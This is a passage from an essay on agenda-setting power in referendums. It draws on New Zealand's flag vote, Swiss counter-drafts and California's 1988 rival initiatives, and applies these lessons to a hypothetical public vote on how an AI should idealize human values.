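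The second vote shows a limit on the filter's power. The American flag expert Ted Kaye told Cham that the final question put people who wanted no change on the same side as people who wanted a change but disliked this design. A narrow shortlist could therefore produce a design that lost the final vote, because most voters found the current flag acceptable. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the setter faced a strong fallback, which voters in a ratification vote might not have.

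### What adding Red Peak changed

Red Peak did not affect which design won the first vote. If it had not been on the paper and every voter had ranked the other four flags in the same order, Lockwood's black, white and blue fern would still have won. His two ferns were so far ahead of the other designs that they would have reached the final count with the same totals. The black, white and blue fern was also leading by 6,089 votes just before Red Peak's ballots were redistributed.

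Adding Red Peak widened the choice, at least for a minority of voters. More than 122,000 people ranked it first, over twice as many as had signed the petition, and it beat two of the panel's own four selections. The petition had evidently picked up support that the panel missed or discounted. The panel misjudged the lower half of its shortlist, but it had a fair idea of what most voters would like, since Lockwood's two flags together took almost 82% of first preferences. The results cannot show how a design that was not on the ballot, such as a Southern Cross without a fern, would have done.

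It is doubtful that the process seemed fairer afterwards. Labour called it an "absolute shambles", and several commenters on SunLive's report objected that the government had bent rules that other designers had obeyed, though these reactions are no substitute for a survey. Suspicion of the panel did continue. The New Zealand Flag Consideration Panel (2016) recorded complaints that its publicity for the second vote favoured the fern. The Advertising Standards Authority received two of these and upheld neither. Key and Mulholland both believe that many people voted on party lines, which a fifth flag could hardly have prevented.

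The concession may have come too late to build much trust. It showed that the shortlist could change under pressure, which may have pleased Red Peak's supporters, but it didn't change how the panel chose designs.

### Filtering thousands of idealization procedures

Suppose the organizers of a ratification vote invite the public to submit procedures for idealizing human values, and they receive thousands. Many lack rules for whose wishes count or what the AI should do when people disagree, and others are inconsistent. Somebody has to reduce the submissions to a handful that voters can study.

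The first screening could decide the result before any panel met. A clerk might reject every text that doesn't state whose wishes count, how much reflection the AI simulates and how it combines the results. That seems a reasonable test of whether a procedure is complete, but D, the option to wait 20 years, specifies none of these things. The clerk would therefore reject it along with the incoherent entries, perhaps without anyone having intended to exclude it.

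Suppose D survives this stage and the shortlist has three places. Four different menus are then possible, and each voter marks one option.

| Menu | Marks | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A 36, B 35, C 29 | A |
| A, B, D | D 40, A 36, B 24 | D |
| A, C, D | D 46, A 36, C 18 | D |
| B, C, D | D 58, B 24, C 18 | D |

D wins on every menu that includes it, except the full menu of four, where A wins. Whoever runs the filter can therefore decide the vote by excluding a single option, without writing any procedure. The number of places on the menu matters too. In the flag case, the deputy prime minister, Bill English, asked Cabinet to waive the usual 28-day wait before new regulations take effect, partly because he argued that a fifth option could only benefit the public by giving it more choice. On the ballot considered here, adding C to a menu of A, B and D would change the winner from D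 to A. English's claim was safer in New Zealand because voters ranked the flags. D would also win here if voters ranked the options.

Experts are the obvious people to run the filter, because someone has to judge whether a procedure can be built. Kaye compares a public vote on flags to a vote on how much steel to put in a bridge. But experts on idealization have usually spent years on one approach. The artist Dick Frizzell raised a similar concern in Newshub's *Criticism over panel chosen for flag referendum* (2016), welcoming a panel without designers because designers would bring their own agenda. Experts who prefer something like coherent extrapolated volition might find that the best three submissions are all versions of A, and they could do this in good faith if they judged each text separately, as the flag panel did.

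This bias does not always help the experts' preferred option. With two versions of A and one of B on the ballot, the 64 voters who prefer B to A would all mark B, and it would win easily. A version of A would be certain to win only if the shortlist contained nothing else and voters could not reject the whole list. An expert who wanted to steer the vote to A would do better with the original menu of A, B and C. A shortlist of similar options is therefore poor evidence of manipulation by itself, and experts could also manipulate the vote with a varied one.

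Drawing lots would remove the experts' preferences, but the result would depend on how many versions of each idea people had submitted. If 1,000 complete texts remained, of which 600 were versions of A, 200 of B, 150 of C and 50 of D, a random draw of three would have about a 14% chance of including D and about a 22% chance of producing only versions of A. A well-known idea attracts more imitations, and a determined group could send in hundreds of slightly altered copies. The organizers could instead draw from the four underlying ideas, which would give D a three in four chance, but a person or a program would then have to filter the texts again by deciding which ones express the same idea. A lottery would also give a careless text the same chance as a careful one.

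Counting supporters works surprisingly well on this ballot. If each voter endorses a favourite, C comes last and drops out, and D wins the vote. But the result depends on who takes part. If only half of D's 22 supporters endorsed it, C's 18 supporters would outnumber them, D would drop out instead, and A would win. This is a real risk, because people who would like to wait may be less eager to campaign than people with a procedure to promote. Counting only favourites also leaves out D's strength as a second choice. And if A's 36 supporters had to choose among hundreds of versions of it, they might split so widely that no version qualified.

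New Zealand's experience offers evidence both for and against shortlisting by popularity. The petition for Red Peak was a better measure of that design's appeal than the panel's judgment. But the best-remembered entry from 2015 is a joke, a kiwi firing a laser from its eyes. Mulholland told Cham that some panel members joked about shortlisting it, but that voters might have chosen it for a laugh. If the panel had gone by the number of supporters, it would have had no grounds for leaving the design out.

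The last method addresses Morgan's complaint. The organizers could require the shortlisted procedures to differ on named dimensions, such as whose wishes count. This would keep out near-duplicates, but it carries the risk the flag panel feared, that an inferior text could displace a better one merely by being different. It would also shift the argument to how the dimensions are named. The panel's own categories divided its shortlist into two types, ferns and koru, while Morgan counted only one because he regarded the koru as another piece of fern.

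For procedures, the dimensions in the clerk's checklist (whose wishes, how much reflection and how to combine the results) could easily yield A, B and C. That menu would look varied, but the drafter who wants A would have written the same one. Adding a dimension, such as when the public may reopen the question, would make room for D. The organizers could fix the dimensions before submissions open, when they would not yet know exactly which texts would fail. But anyone who had followed the subject would expect a proposal to wait, and could choose the dimensions with that in mind.

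## Swiss cantons: counter-drafts backed by signatures

The petitioners in Newfoundland and New Zealand had to persuade someone in power to put their option on the ballot, but voters in a few Swiss cantons can require it. After the cantonal parliament passes a bill, voters can propose a complete alternative text, called a counter-draft. If a fixed number of voters sign it, the authorities must put both texts to a public vote. Swiss lawyers call this right the constructive referendum because it lets opponents of a bill offer a replacement, whereas an ordinary referendum only lets them vote the bill down.

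*Das konstruktive Referendum* (Glaser, Serdült and Somer, 2016) compares the three cantons that have used the constructive referendum at the ballot box. Bern created the right in its constitution of 1993. Nidwalden adopted it in 1996 so that citizens could still amend bills after the canton gave up its Landsgemeinde, an open-air assembly where they had that power. Zurich introduced it in 2005 and abolished it seven years later. Glarus still has a Landsgemeinde, where a single voter can propose an amendment, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Konstruktives Referendum* (2022).

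### From bill to ballot

In Bern the process starts when the cantonal parliament, the Grand Council, passes a law or a decision of principle. Opponents have three months from publication to collect 10,000 valid signatures for a counter-draft. They must submit a finished text, since the Grand Council may not rewrite it. The Grand Council checks that the text is lawful and can recommend how people should vote on it. The signatures also count as a demand for a referendum, so the Grand Council's version cannot take effect without a vote.

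The ballot paper asks three questions:

1. Do you prefer the official bill to the existing law?
2. Do you prefer the counter-draft to the existing law?
3. If voters accept both, which should take effect?

The third, the deciding question, determines which draft takes effect if both win a majority. Voters may say yes to both drafts, and officials count each question separately and ignore blanks. If only one draft wins a majority, it takes effect regardless of the third question. If neither does, the existing law stays.

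People who reject both drafts can still answer the deciding question. *Jahresbericht 2025* (2025), the annual report of the political party SVP Kanton Bern, gives figures for a February 2025 vote in which Bern used the same three questions for a citizens' initiative on solar power and parliament's counter-proposal. The counter-proposal got 185,337 yes votes, but about 198,000 people, calculated from the report's figures, chose it in the deciding question. At least 12,000 people therefore preferred it to the initiative without having voted for it.

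Supporters of the right to propose a counter-draft argue that it lets opponents challenge one clause without defeating the whole bill. They also expect fewer "unholy alliances", in which people with opposite objections join to defeat a bill and leave nothing in its place. Critics reply that a counter-draft can undo a compromise that parliament negotiated as a package, and that its sponsors must write it in a hurry.

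### The record in three cantons

Glaser and colleagues list every vote on a Bernese counter-draft up to 2016.

| Vote | Subject | Yes to official bill | Yes to counter-draft | Preferred counter-draft | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1997 | Taxes | 63.3% | 39.2% | 35.5% | Bill |
| Nov 1997 | Hospitals | 63.1% | 37.4% | 32.1% | Bill |
| Nov 1997 | Water use | 45.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% | Counter-draft |
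| Sept 2002 | Water charges | 34.8% | 69.1% | 71.0% | Counter-draft |
| Nov 2004 | Public-sector pay | 51.6% | 49.4% | 51.1% | Bill |
| June 2005 | Hospitals | 50.5% | 65.7% | 63.7% | Counter-draft |
| Feb 2008 | Taxes | 60.6% | 54.3% | 50.9% | Counter-draft |
| Feb 2011 | Vehicle tax | 52.7% | 50.4% | 50.1% | Neither (vote repeated) |
| May 2011 | Energy | 32.1% | 79.0% | 74.0% | Counter-draft |
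| Sept 2012 | Vehicle tax, repeat | 44.9% | 53.8% | 54.7% | Counter-draft |

The counter-draft came out ahead in seven of the ten votes. Two of the seven were about the same vehicle tax, so it came out ahead on six of nine separate questions. Année Politique Suisse counted seven of 11 by April 2022, so the counter-draft failed in the one vote after those ten. Bern does not seem to have voted on another.

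In four of the seven cases, voters rejected the official bill and accepted the counter-draft. If they had voted on the official bill alone, with the same preferences, the old law would have stayed in force. In the other three, voters accepted both and chose the counter-draft in the deciding question. An ordinary referendum would have passed the official bill without showing that a majority preferred the counter-draft.

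Parliament was not always on the losing side. In 2002 the Grand Council itself recommended the counter-draft, which suggests that signatures can prompt a drafter to reconsider.

No counter-draft has prevailed in the other two cantons. Nidwalden's voters considered eight in seven votes and accepted two, one on the size of the cantonal government and one on how to choose judges. But they also accepted parliament's versions and preferred those by 57.3% and 58.3%. Zurich's voters rejected all eight put to them, though one on hospital staffing reached 48.98% in 2012.

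Glaser and colleagues infer that the right to submit a counter-draft meets a need in Bern. Signature thresholds may explain part of the contrast with Nidwalden. A counter-draft to a law there needs only 250 signatures, less than 1% of the 2000 electorate reported in Chancellerie fédérale's *Votation no 468*, so texts with little support can reach the ballot. In 2007 the Nidwalden parliament proposed raising child allowances from 200 to 220 francs a month, a party proposed 350, and 86% of voters rejected the party's proposal.

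A counter-draft can be useful even if it loses. In the setter model, a proposal may beat the fallback only because the fallback is bad. In Nidwalden, voters preferred parliament's text, with seven government members, to a counter-draft with five, so parliament's text beat a serious rival as well as the old law.

### Results that a simpler count would have reversed

The counter-draft in the 2008 tax vote raised the deduction for children, excluded higher incomes from the rate cut and gave less relief on wealth. Voters approved both proposals, the official bill with 60.6% and the counter-draft with 54.3%. On the deciding question, 50.9% preferred the counter-draft, so it became law.

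These answers are consistent. The first two questions compare each draft with the existing law, so a person who likes both drafts votes yes on both, which doesn't show which one they think is better. In 2008 both drafts beat the existing law and the counter-draft beat the bill, so a majority preferred the counter-draft to each of the other two options.

The canton of Jura has no deciding question. If voters accept both an initiative and an official counter-proposal, the text with the larger share of yes votes wins. Some American states settle conflicts between approved measures in a similar way. Glaser and colleagues calculated that the Jura rule would have changed two of the ten results in Bern, the 2008 vote and the vehicle-tax vote of February 2011. Parliament's bill would have won both.

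They consider either method a fair way to establish what voters want. The Jura rule has some merit, because a six-point lead in acceptance arguably counts for more than a bare majority on a third question that some voters skip. But it rewards people for rejecting a rival text they could accept, since every insincere no lowers the rival's share. It also lets a drafter win with a text even when a majority prefers the rival. The deciding question seems better for a vote intended to limit agenda-setting power.

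These votes can be very close. In February 2011 the counter-draft proposed to cut the vehicle tax by a third for every owner. Voters accepted both the official bill and the counter-draft, and the counter-draft won the deciding question by 165,977 to 165,614, a margin of 363. Another 20,339 people left that question blank. A cantonal court ordered a recount, but 29 municipalities had already destroyed ballot papers, so the government called a new vote. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the new vote and declined to limit it to the deciding question. In September 2012 voters rejected the official bill, and 54.7% preferred the counter-draft.

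Members of the Grand Council took the blanks as a sign that the deciding question confused people. The government replied that nobody could trace them to a clear cause. Someone who leaves the question blank may be indifferent, may not understand it, or may have stopped reading. A more recent count suggests that the deciding question is only part of the cause. Staatskanzlei des Kantons Bern's *Eidgenössische Volksabstimmung 08.03.2026* (2026) gives figures from one district for a national vote on an initiative about cash, a counter-proposal and a deciding question. Of 16,440 ballots, 309 were blank on the initiative, 870 on the counter-proposal and 959 on the deciding question, so most of the increase came with the counter-proposal.

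In November 2004, voters decided whether experience should raise public employees' pay. A majority preferred the official bill to the existing law, the existing law to the counter-draft, and the counter-draft to the official bill, so each option lost to another. The bill took effect because it was the only draft that a majority preferred to the existing law. Bochsler (2009), in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, describes this as a rare real case of a voting cycle and argues that strategic voting may have caused it. Glaser and colleagues suspect that the 18,109 blank answers to the deciding question caused it.

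Strategic voting could have produced the cycle quite easily. Supporters of the bill who feared losing the deciding question had a reason to vote against the counter-draft, even if they preferred it to the existing law. Only 50.6% rejected the counter-draft, so a small number of such votes would have been enough to defeat it. The deciding question weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

### How official drafters fought back

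Bern's constitution also let the Grand Council attach its own variant to a bill. Until 2022, voters could not propose a counter-draft if the council had done so. The official reason was to avoid overcomplicated ballots, but the rule gave the council, as first drafter, an easy way to block a rival draft.

In 2016, Glaser and colleagues knew of only three variants that had reached the ballot, and they thought it unproven that variants were being used purely as a tactic. Later evidence strengthened that suspicion. Kanton Bern's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 15. Mai 2022* (2022), the official booklet for the vote on changing the rule, summarises a 2019 expert opinion. By then the Grand Council had considered eight variants and adopted five. According to the opinion, blocking a counter-draft was a recognisable motive in six of the eight cases.

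Voters saw three variants, in 2000, 2014 and 2016, and each time a majority preferred the main bill. By contrast, voters preferred the citizens' counter-draft in eight of ten deciding questions. The numbers are small, and some variants may have been sincere attempts to rescue a bill with one unpopular clause. Still, two options from the same drafter do not necessarily give voters much of a choice.

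In May 2022 Bern's voters reversed the priority, so a valid counter-draft now displaces the Grand Council's variant. *Kantonale Volksabstimmung 15.05.2022* (Staatskanzlei des Kantons Bern, 2022) records 212,524 votes in favour and 36,374 against, or 85.4% yes, on a turnout of 34.8%. The Grand Council had recommended the change by 121 to 21, so most members were willing to give up the tactic once it had become embarrassing.

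In the canton of Bern, the Grand Council can order a mandatory vote on a bill if at least 100 of its 160 members agree, and voters then cannot submit a counter-draft. The canton argues that a bill with so much support must already contain a compromise. That may be true in an elected parliament with many parties, but the argument would be much less reassuring for a body whose members the drafter had picked.

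Zurich's parliament could not block rival counter-drafts by adding a variant, but it decided whether they were valid. The usual test was whether a counter-draft dealt with the same subject as the bill. Parliament invalidated one on tax strategy and another that opposed new or longer runways at Zurich airport. The Federal Supreme Court overturned both decisions in 2010. It held that parliament could have removed only part of the tax text, and that parliament had demanded too close a connection between the runway text and the airport bill. Both counter-drafts went to a vote in 2011 and lost.

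The court did allow parliament to be somewhat stricter with counter-drafts than with its own counter-proposals, because counter-drafts needed relatively few signatures and were open to abuse. Some test of this kind is hard to avoid, since without one a group could attach an unrelated demand to a popular bill. But Zurich let parliament judge drafts that competed with its own, and the runway text reached voters only because its sponsors could appeal to a court outside the canton.

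A drafter may also try to alter a rival text. Before the repeat vote of 2012, the Grand Council changed when the vehicle-tax counter-draft would take effect. The court accepted this as a technical adjustment that avoided a retroactive tax, but confirmed that the Grand Council could not change its substance. Newfoundland's petitioners had no such rule to protect them when Noel-Baker reworded their option.

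### More drafts, many more questions

Three questions are manageable, but the number rises quickly with each added draft. With *n* drafts, voters must answer *n* questions to compare each draft with the fallback and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 to compare the drafts with one another.

| Drafts | Yes-or-no questions | Deciding questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
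| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

Nidwalden avoids some of this by asking voters to rank the drafts, since a ranking shows which draft a voter prefers in every pairing. It did so in 2013, when two counter-drafts opposed a bill to introduce proportional representation. Voters accepted only the bill, so the rankings had no effect, but they formed a clear order without a cycle. Nearly 13% of those who answered the extra questions gave no preference in one of the pairings, about twice the share of blanks in Bern's vote of February 2011. A single vote cannot show whether the extra draft was the reason.

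Zurich's government could either put competing texts to a single vote, with deciding questions, or hold several votes in succession. Separate votes shorten each ballot paper but let the organizer control the order and timing.

Zurich put the full set of six questions to its voters on 15 May 2011, when two counter-drafts opposed a tax bill, and voters rejected all three proposals. The canton voted on 21 proposals that year, sometimes as many as ten on one day, and the government and parliament occasionally gave contradictory advice. The government complained that the constructive referendum was too demanding, weakened parliament, slowed legislation, tired voters and invited misuse by political parties. In April 2012 parliament voted 88 to 56 to abolish it, and on 23 September 59.6% of voters agreed. On the same day, Bern's voters adopted the vehicle-tax counter-draft.

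Glaser and colleagues reply that the crowded ballot of 2011 damaged the right's reputation, and that much of the confusion had other causes. They cite criticism that Zurich should first have tried a higher signature threshold or limits on which bills voters could challenge. This is a fair explanation of the public vote, but not of why parliament wanted abolition. Members had proposed restricting or ending the right between October 2009 and February 2010, more than a year before the crowded ballot, because of the dispute over which counter-drafts were valid.

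The worry about complexity had already arisen outside Zurich in 2000, when Swiss voters rejected a proposal to introduce the constructive referendum for national laws. According to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Voters reject change to referendum system*, opponents said that people would struggle to understand the issues, and the government feared for the spirit of consensus. Only 34.1% voted yes, and every canton voted no, according to the Chancellerie fédérale results. Bern and Nidwalden, which already had the right at cantonal level, were slightly less favourable than the country as a whole. Bern had voted on three counter-drafts by then. In 2022, after voting on 11, it chose overwhelmingly to strengthen the right, although turnout was low and the question was narrower than in 2000.

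One possible reform is to allow only one counter-draft per bill, perhaps the first to qualify or the one with the most signatures. This would keep the ballot at three questions, but it would also let the drafter's friends qualify a weak rival first.

Even a sincere rival could exploit such a limit. In the earlier example on the 0-to-100 scale, the median voter is at 50, the fallback at 20 and the official draft at 78. A group that wants the AI to stay close to people's present views could file a counter-draft at 23, which would beat both the fallback and the official draft because it is slightly closer to 50 than either. That group would then have replaced the official drafters as agenda setter. If others can file too, somebody can propose 50, which beats all three.

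### A counter-draft to A

Suppose the drafter of the sample ballot proposes only A, under which the AI acts on what better-informed versions of all adults would agree on. A group collects signatures for A2, which is identical except that it includes children. The fallback is that the AI's developer decides alone. The voters' rankings of A, B, C and D do not show how they compare A or A2 with this fallback, so the following answers are an additional assumption.

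| Voters | A | A2 | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 who rank A first | Yes | Yes | A |
| 12 who rank A first | Yes | Yes | A2 |
| 18 who rank A last | Yes | No | A |
| 16 who rank A last | No | Yes | A2 |
| 30 who rank A last | No | No | A2 |

A has 54 yes votes and A2 has 52, so both beat the fallback. A2 wins the deciding question by 58 to 42 and takes effect. Under the Jura rule, A would have won.

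The 30 voters who want neither text decide the outcome. Without them, A would lead by 42 to 28. They oppose the procedure, but they will live under the result too, so they should have a say in its details. With a counter-draft on the ballot, the drafter can no longer rely on the threat that the developer will decide alone. A terrible fallback helps both texts, and the deciding question selects the one that more people prefer.

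The constructive referendum suits this example well because the dispute concerns one clause. People who like everything in A except its treatment of children do not have to vote against the whole procedure. But the critics' point about packages is stronger here than for a vehicle tax. Adding young children would raise the question of what a better-informed two-year-old would want, and might require new rules for how the AI handles disagreement. Three months is a short time to discover these problems, and nobody could fix the text after submission. An organizer could allow a year and let technical reviewers point out faults, as long as the sponsors decided whether to correct them.

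A2 does not help the majority who prefer B, C or D. Supporters of D, the option to wait, would need their own counter-draft, which at Bern's threshold would require only two signatures from the 100 voters. They would probably have trouble with the test that Zurich's parliament applied. The drafter could claim that D is on a different subject because the bill is about how to idealize values and D is about whether to do it yet. Bern's law also does not allow counter-drafts to constitutional amendments, which a ratification vote would resemble. Nidwalden allows them but doubles the number of signatures required.

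If D gets past these obstacles, it beats A on the deciding question by 64 to 36. But D must first beat the fallback, and A's supporters could try to block it there by voting no. They all rank D second and may well prefer it to leaving the developer in charge. Suppose that 50 of the other 64 voters also accept D. With honest answers, D has 86 yes votes. If A's 36 supporters all vote no, D has only 50, one short of a majority, and fails. A then takes effect if at least 15 of the other voters accept it. D would still win the deciding question by 64 to 36, but this would not affect the outcome, much as happened with the counter-draft in Bern in 2004. This plan needs discipline and good polling, and if A also fell short of a majority, its supporters would get the fallback.

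If groups filed B, C and D against A, voters would face ten questions. D would win all three of its pairings and take effect if a majority also accepted it. The split between B and C, which let A win the original ballot, would no longer matter, because voters could approve more than one text.

### Signatures from a country and from the world

Bern had 744,950 eligible voters in May 2022, according to the Staatskanzlei des Kantons Bern, so 10,000 signatures are 1.34% of the electorate. The petition for Red Peak, signed by about 1.6% of New Zealand's enrolled voters, would have met this threshold. Switzerland's national requirements are similar. In 2000, the 50,000 signatures needed for a referendum were about 1.1% of the electorate, and the 100,000 needed for an initiative were about 2.1%.

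| Electorate | Signatures at Bern's share | Per day over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Bern, 744,950 | 10,000 | 110 |
| A country with 50 million voters | 671,000 | 7,400 |
| The world, if 5 billion people could vote | 67 million | 738,000 |

A party or a large campaign could probably collect 671,000 signatures. A draft that needed 67 million would probably be sponsored by a government, a major religion or a company with a very large user base, possibly the developer that wrote the official draft. Even in Switzerland, organized groups such as parties, hospital doctors and opponents of flight paths sponsored many of the counter-drafts. Applied worldwide, Bern's signature share would protect established organizations from competition by ordinary citizens.

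Checking 67 million signatures at one minute each would take about 560 people a full year. Officials could check a random sample instead, but they would need to compare it with a register of the world's voters, and none exists.

If the threshold stayed at 10,000 signatures, thousands of groups among 5 billion people could reach it, and the ballot would need millions of questions. An organizer who sets a low threshold therefore needs a filter, and whoever runs the filter gains the power that the New Zealand panel had. A rule that admits the texts with the most signatures is harder to abuse than a panel, but it favours the sponsors with the widest reach.

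The organizer could also measure support with a poll instead of a large signature drive. A text with a modest number of signatures would qualify for a poll of randomly chosen voters, and it would go on the ballot if enough of them wanted it there. With 10,000 respondents, true support of 1.34% would normally show up as between 1.1% and 1.6%, whether the electorate was one country or the whole world. Small groups could then compete with large ones, at least if respondents had time to read the texts. The poll would still be a poor test of commitment, because saying yes to a pollster takes much less effort than collecting signatures.

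## California 1988: rival initiatives and the theory of competing drafters

In Bern, citizens write a counter-draft to a bill that parliament has already passed. Californians can propose laws, called initiatives, without waiting for an official bill. An initiative goes on the ballot if its backers collect enough voters' signatures within a fixed period (150 days in 1988), so several groups can put forward rival texts on one subject. Voters say yes or no to each text, but there is no deciding question about which one they prefer. In 1988, Californians voted on two rival campaign-finance initiatives in June and five rival insurance initiatives in November.

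### The five insurance initiatives

Proposition 103, backed by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, required insurers to cut their rates for car and other property insurance by at least 20%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 103 (1988)*. Insurers would also need a public hearing and the insurance commissioner's approval before changing rates. The insurance industry campaigned for Proposition 104, a no-fault scheme in which drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the accident, and for Proposition 106, which limited lawyers' fees. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that supports Proposition 103, says the industry's attacks on lawyers provoked the state's trial lawyers to sponsor Proposition 100, a less comprehensive version of 103. A dissident insurer was behind Proposition 101.

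The vote counts below come from the Los Angeles Times' *State Election Returns*, with 99.9% of precincts counted, and the final spending figures come from the same newspaper's *$23 a Vote*.

| Proposition | Main backers | Spent in favour | Yes votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | $16.5 million | 3,649,381 | 41.0% |
| 101 | A dissident insurer | $5.49 million | 1,161,440 | 13.3% |
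| 103 | Consumer campaigners | just over $3 million | 4,580,818 | 51.1% |
| 104 | Insurers | $55.87 million | 2,253,691 | 25.3% |
| 106 | Insurers | $3.68 million | 4,039,697 | 46.7% |

Opponents of 100 and 103, mostly insurers, spent another $14.99 million. These sums total about $99.5 million, slightly less than the newspaper's figure of "more than $100 million" for the whole contest. Insurers spent about $23 per vote for Proposition 104, while the campaign for 103 spent less than a dollar per vote. The industry's campaign chief pointed out that insurers stood to lose $4 billion in the first year if 103 took effect, so even $56 million was small by comparison.

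Voters seem to have coped with the five texts fairly well. Confused voters tend to vote no, and if most people had done that, all five initiatives would probably have failed. Few people skipped the insurance questions either. Between 8.65 and 8.96 million voted on each, compared with 7.99 million on a measure about justice courts. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* thought voters had picked the text with the weakest ties to special interests. That fits the result for 103 but fits less well with 106, which insurers supported and which came within 3.3 points of half the vote.

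*Ballot Box Representation* (2024) also used data on California propositions and found that people can choose the alternatives that match their ideology, and do so better with more information. Voters themselves were less confident. Stein, in *The California Constitution and the Counter-Initiative Quagmire*, cites a 1990 poll in which 84% agreed that there were too many complex initiatives for the average voter to choose intelligently, but the poll measured people's opinion of the average voter, not how often anyone voted for the wrong text.

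Propositions 100, 101 and 104 contained clauses to cancel any rival that passed with fewer votes, according to a correction in the Los Angeles Times (1988). Nobody had to apply the clauses, because only Proposition 103 passed. But in June, two rival measures had both passed.

### Propositions 68 and 73

Proposition 68 came from a coalition that included the League of Women Voters and the reform group Common Cause. It limited contributions to candidates for the state legislature and gave public money to those who accepted spending limits. Proposition 73 came from a group of sitting legislators. It limited contributions to candidates for every state and local office and banned public funding.

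Stein reports that supporters of Proposition 68 raised about $800,000. The backers of Proposition 73 opened no campaign office, bought no advertising and did not expect to raise more than $100,000. Shortly before the vote, opponents of both measures ran television advertisements suggesting that members of the Ku Klux Klan could get taxpayers' money under 68. Proposition 68 passed with 53% of the vote and 73 with 58%. A spokesman for 68 complained that 73 had "slid through on the backs of our effort".

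Under California's constitution, if two approved measures conflict, the provisions of the one with more yes votes prevail. Officials and judges disagreed about whether this applied clause by clause. The Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces campaign law, kept a few parts of Proposition 68 that did not seem to conflict with Proposition 73, and an appeal court kept more. Combining the measures had odd effects, such as a contribution limit that appeared in neither text. Under 73, a donor could give a state senator $4,000 over a four-year term, but 68's ban on raising money outside election years cut that to $2,000.

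In *Taxpayers to Limit Campaign Spending v. Fair Pol. Practices Com* (1990), the California Supreme Court refused to merge the two laws. It held that when rival initiatives each set up a comprehensive scheme on the same subject, or when their sponsors offer them as all-or-nothing alternatives, the one with more votes takes effect and the other has no effect at all. The court reasoned that nobody could tell whether the same people had approved both, let alone whether those people wanted a mixture. If every voter answered both questions, the totals show only that at least 11% voted yes on both.

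Federal courts then struck down 73's contribution limits for ordinary elections because they applied to each fiscal year instead of each election, which the courts found unfair to challengers. Fundraising rose by tens of millions of dollars after the rulings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Asked to Revive Prop. 68’s Limits on Campaign Spending*. Supporters of 68 asked the California Supreme Court to revive their text, but it refused in *Gerken v. Fair Political Practices Com* (1993) because a substantial part of 73, a ban on sending newsletters and mass mailings at public expense, was still in force. Neither measure's contribution limits now applied to ordinary elections, although voters had approved both on the same day.

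Supporters of Proposition 68 had called Proposition 73 a trick to defeat real reform. Its effect suited opponents of 68, but at least one of its drafters seems to have sincerely opposed public funding. When the legislature voted in 2016 to allow such funding in some circumstances, Quentin Kopp, who had helped draft 73, joined a lawsuit against the new law, and a court struck it down.

### What the highest-vote rule rewards

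Gilbert and Levine (2009), in *Less Can Be More*, studied the highest-vote rule with spatial models like the 0-to-100 line. They found that the proposal with the most yes votes is not consistently the closest to the median voter, so the rule can go against the majority.

Suppose the fallback is at 20 on the line, voters' favourites are evenly spread from 0 to 100, and everyone answers each question honestly.

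| Text | Yes votes | Voters who would prefer a text at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 79% | 64% |
| 30 | 75% | 60% |
| 50 | 65% | not applicable |
| 78 | 51% | 64% |

The text at 22 gets the most yes votes because it changes least, and almost every voter above the fallback finds it slightly better than passing nothing. If 22 and 50 are both on the ballot, both pass and 22 takes effect, although 64% of voters prefer 50. With Bern's deciding question, 50 would take effect.

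A group that wants no change can therefore counter a popular reform with only a small concession, by sponsoring a much weaker one. It has to concede something because, as Hugh-Jones (2010) notes in *Sophisticated Voting on Competing Ballot Measures*, a proposal on the far side of the status quo from the median voter would never pass, so it poses no threat to one that might.

Hugh-Jones concludes that rival proposals can block change if voters are naive, but can bring the result closer to the median if voters are strategic. In the example, people who prefer 50 could protect it by voting no to 22, even though they like 22 better than the fallback. If 15% of the electorate did this, 22 would get 64% and lose to 50. Hugh-Jones found evidence in California polls that some people do vote this way, but how many seemed to depend on the campaign. Voting this way also requires some confidence that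 50 will pass, because a voter who rejects 22 may end up with the fallback.

Stein shows that businesses understood how useful a rival initiative could be. In 1990, environmental groups proposed an initiative known as Big Green, which would have banned many pesticides. An agricultural chemicals association wrote in a memorandum that a no campaign would probably not be enough, but "We can win with an alternate initiative." According to Stein, getting an initiative on the ballot cost $500,000 to $1 million, while advertising to defeat one cost $10 million to $20 million. Eight of the 13 initiatives on that November's ballot competed with one another on four subjects, and industries had sponsored four of the eight in response to citizens' initiatives.

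A rival text can help its sponsors even if it fails, because it lets them describe the original as extreme and gives hesitant voters another reason to vote no. Big Green lost, but its opponents also spent heavily on advertising, so it is unclear how much the rival text contributed.

### How a rival can pull the first draft toward the middle

Competition is more likely to moderate the drafts if the ballot asks voters to compare them directly. In the earlier example, with the fallback at 20 and the median voter at 50, a drafter who wants 90 could pass almost 80 if unopposed. If a rival files a draft at 50, a majority prefers it, and the outcome is 50. A drafter who expects a rival therefore has a reason to propose something more moderate from the start.

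How moderate the first draft must be depends on the rival's cost of filing. Suppose the rival's favourite is 10, and it sees the first draft before deciding whether to file. Against a draft at *p*, somewhere between 50 and 80, the rival can win with a text just above 100 − *p*, which is slightly closer to the median voter at 50. This moves the result by about 2(*p* − 50) points. If the rival considers a move of *c* points just worth the cost of filing, it files only when 2(*p* − 50) is more than *c*. The first drafter can therefore go up to 50 + *c*/2 without prompting the rival to file.

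| Cost to the rival, in points | Highest draft that deters the rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 |
| 30 | 65 |
| 60 or more | just under 80 |

When entry is cheap, the threat of a rival draft is enough to bring the first draft close to 50, even if the rival never files. When entry is expensive, the first drafter has nearly as much power as before. Either situation can produce a ballot with only one draft, so the number of drafts doesn't show how strong the competition is.

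The threat also fails if every possible rival leans the same way. Suppose the drafters' favourites are 70, 80 and 90, and filing is free. The drafter at 70 can beat the other two but has no reason to go lower, so voters get 70. Ten more drafters between 70 and 90 would not change this result, but one at 50 would.

Rivals can also collude. The drafter at 90 could pay the drafter at 10 to stay out, or offer a job or a concession on another subject in return. Both may gain from the deal, but voters in the middle lose a text that would have beaten the first draft.

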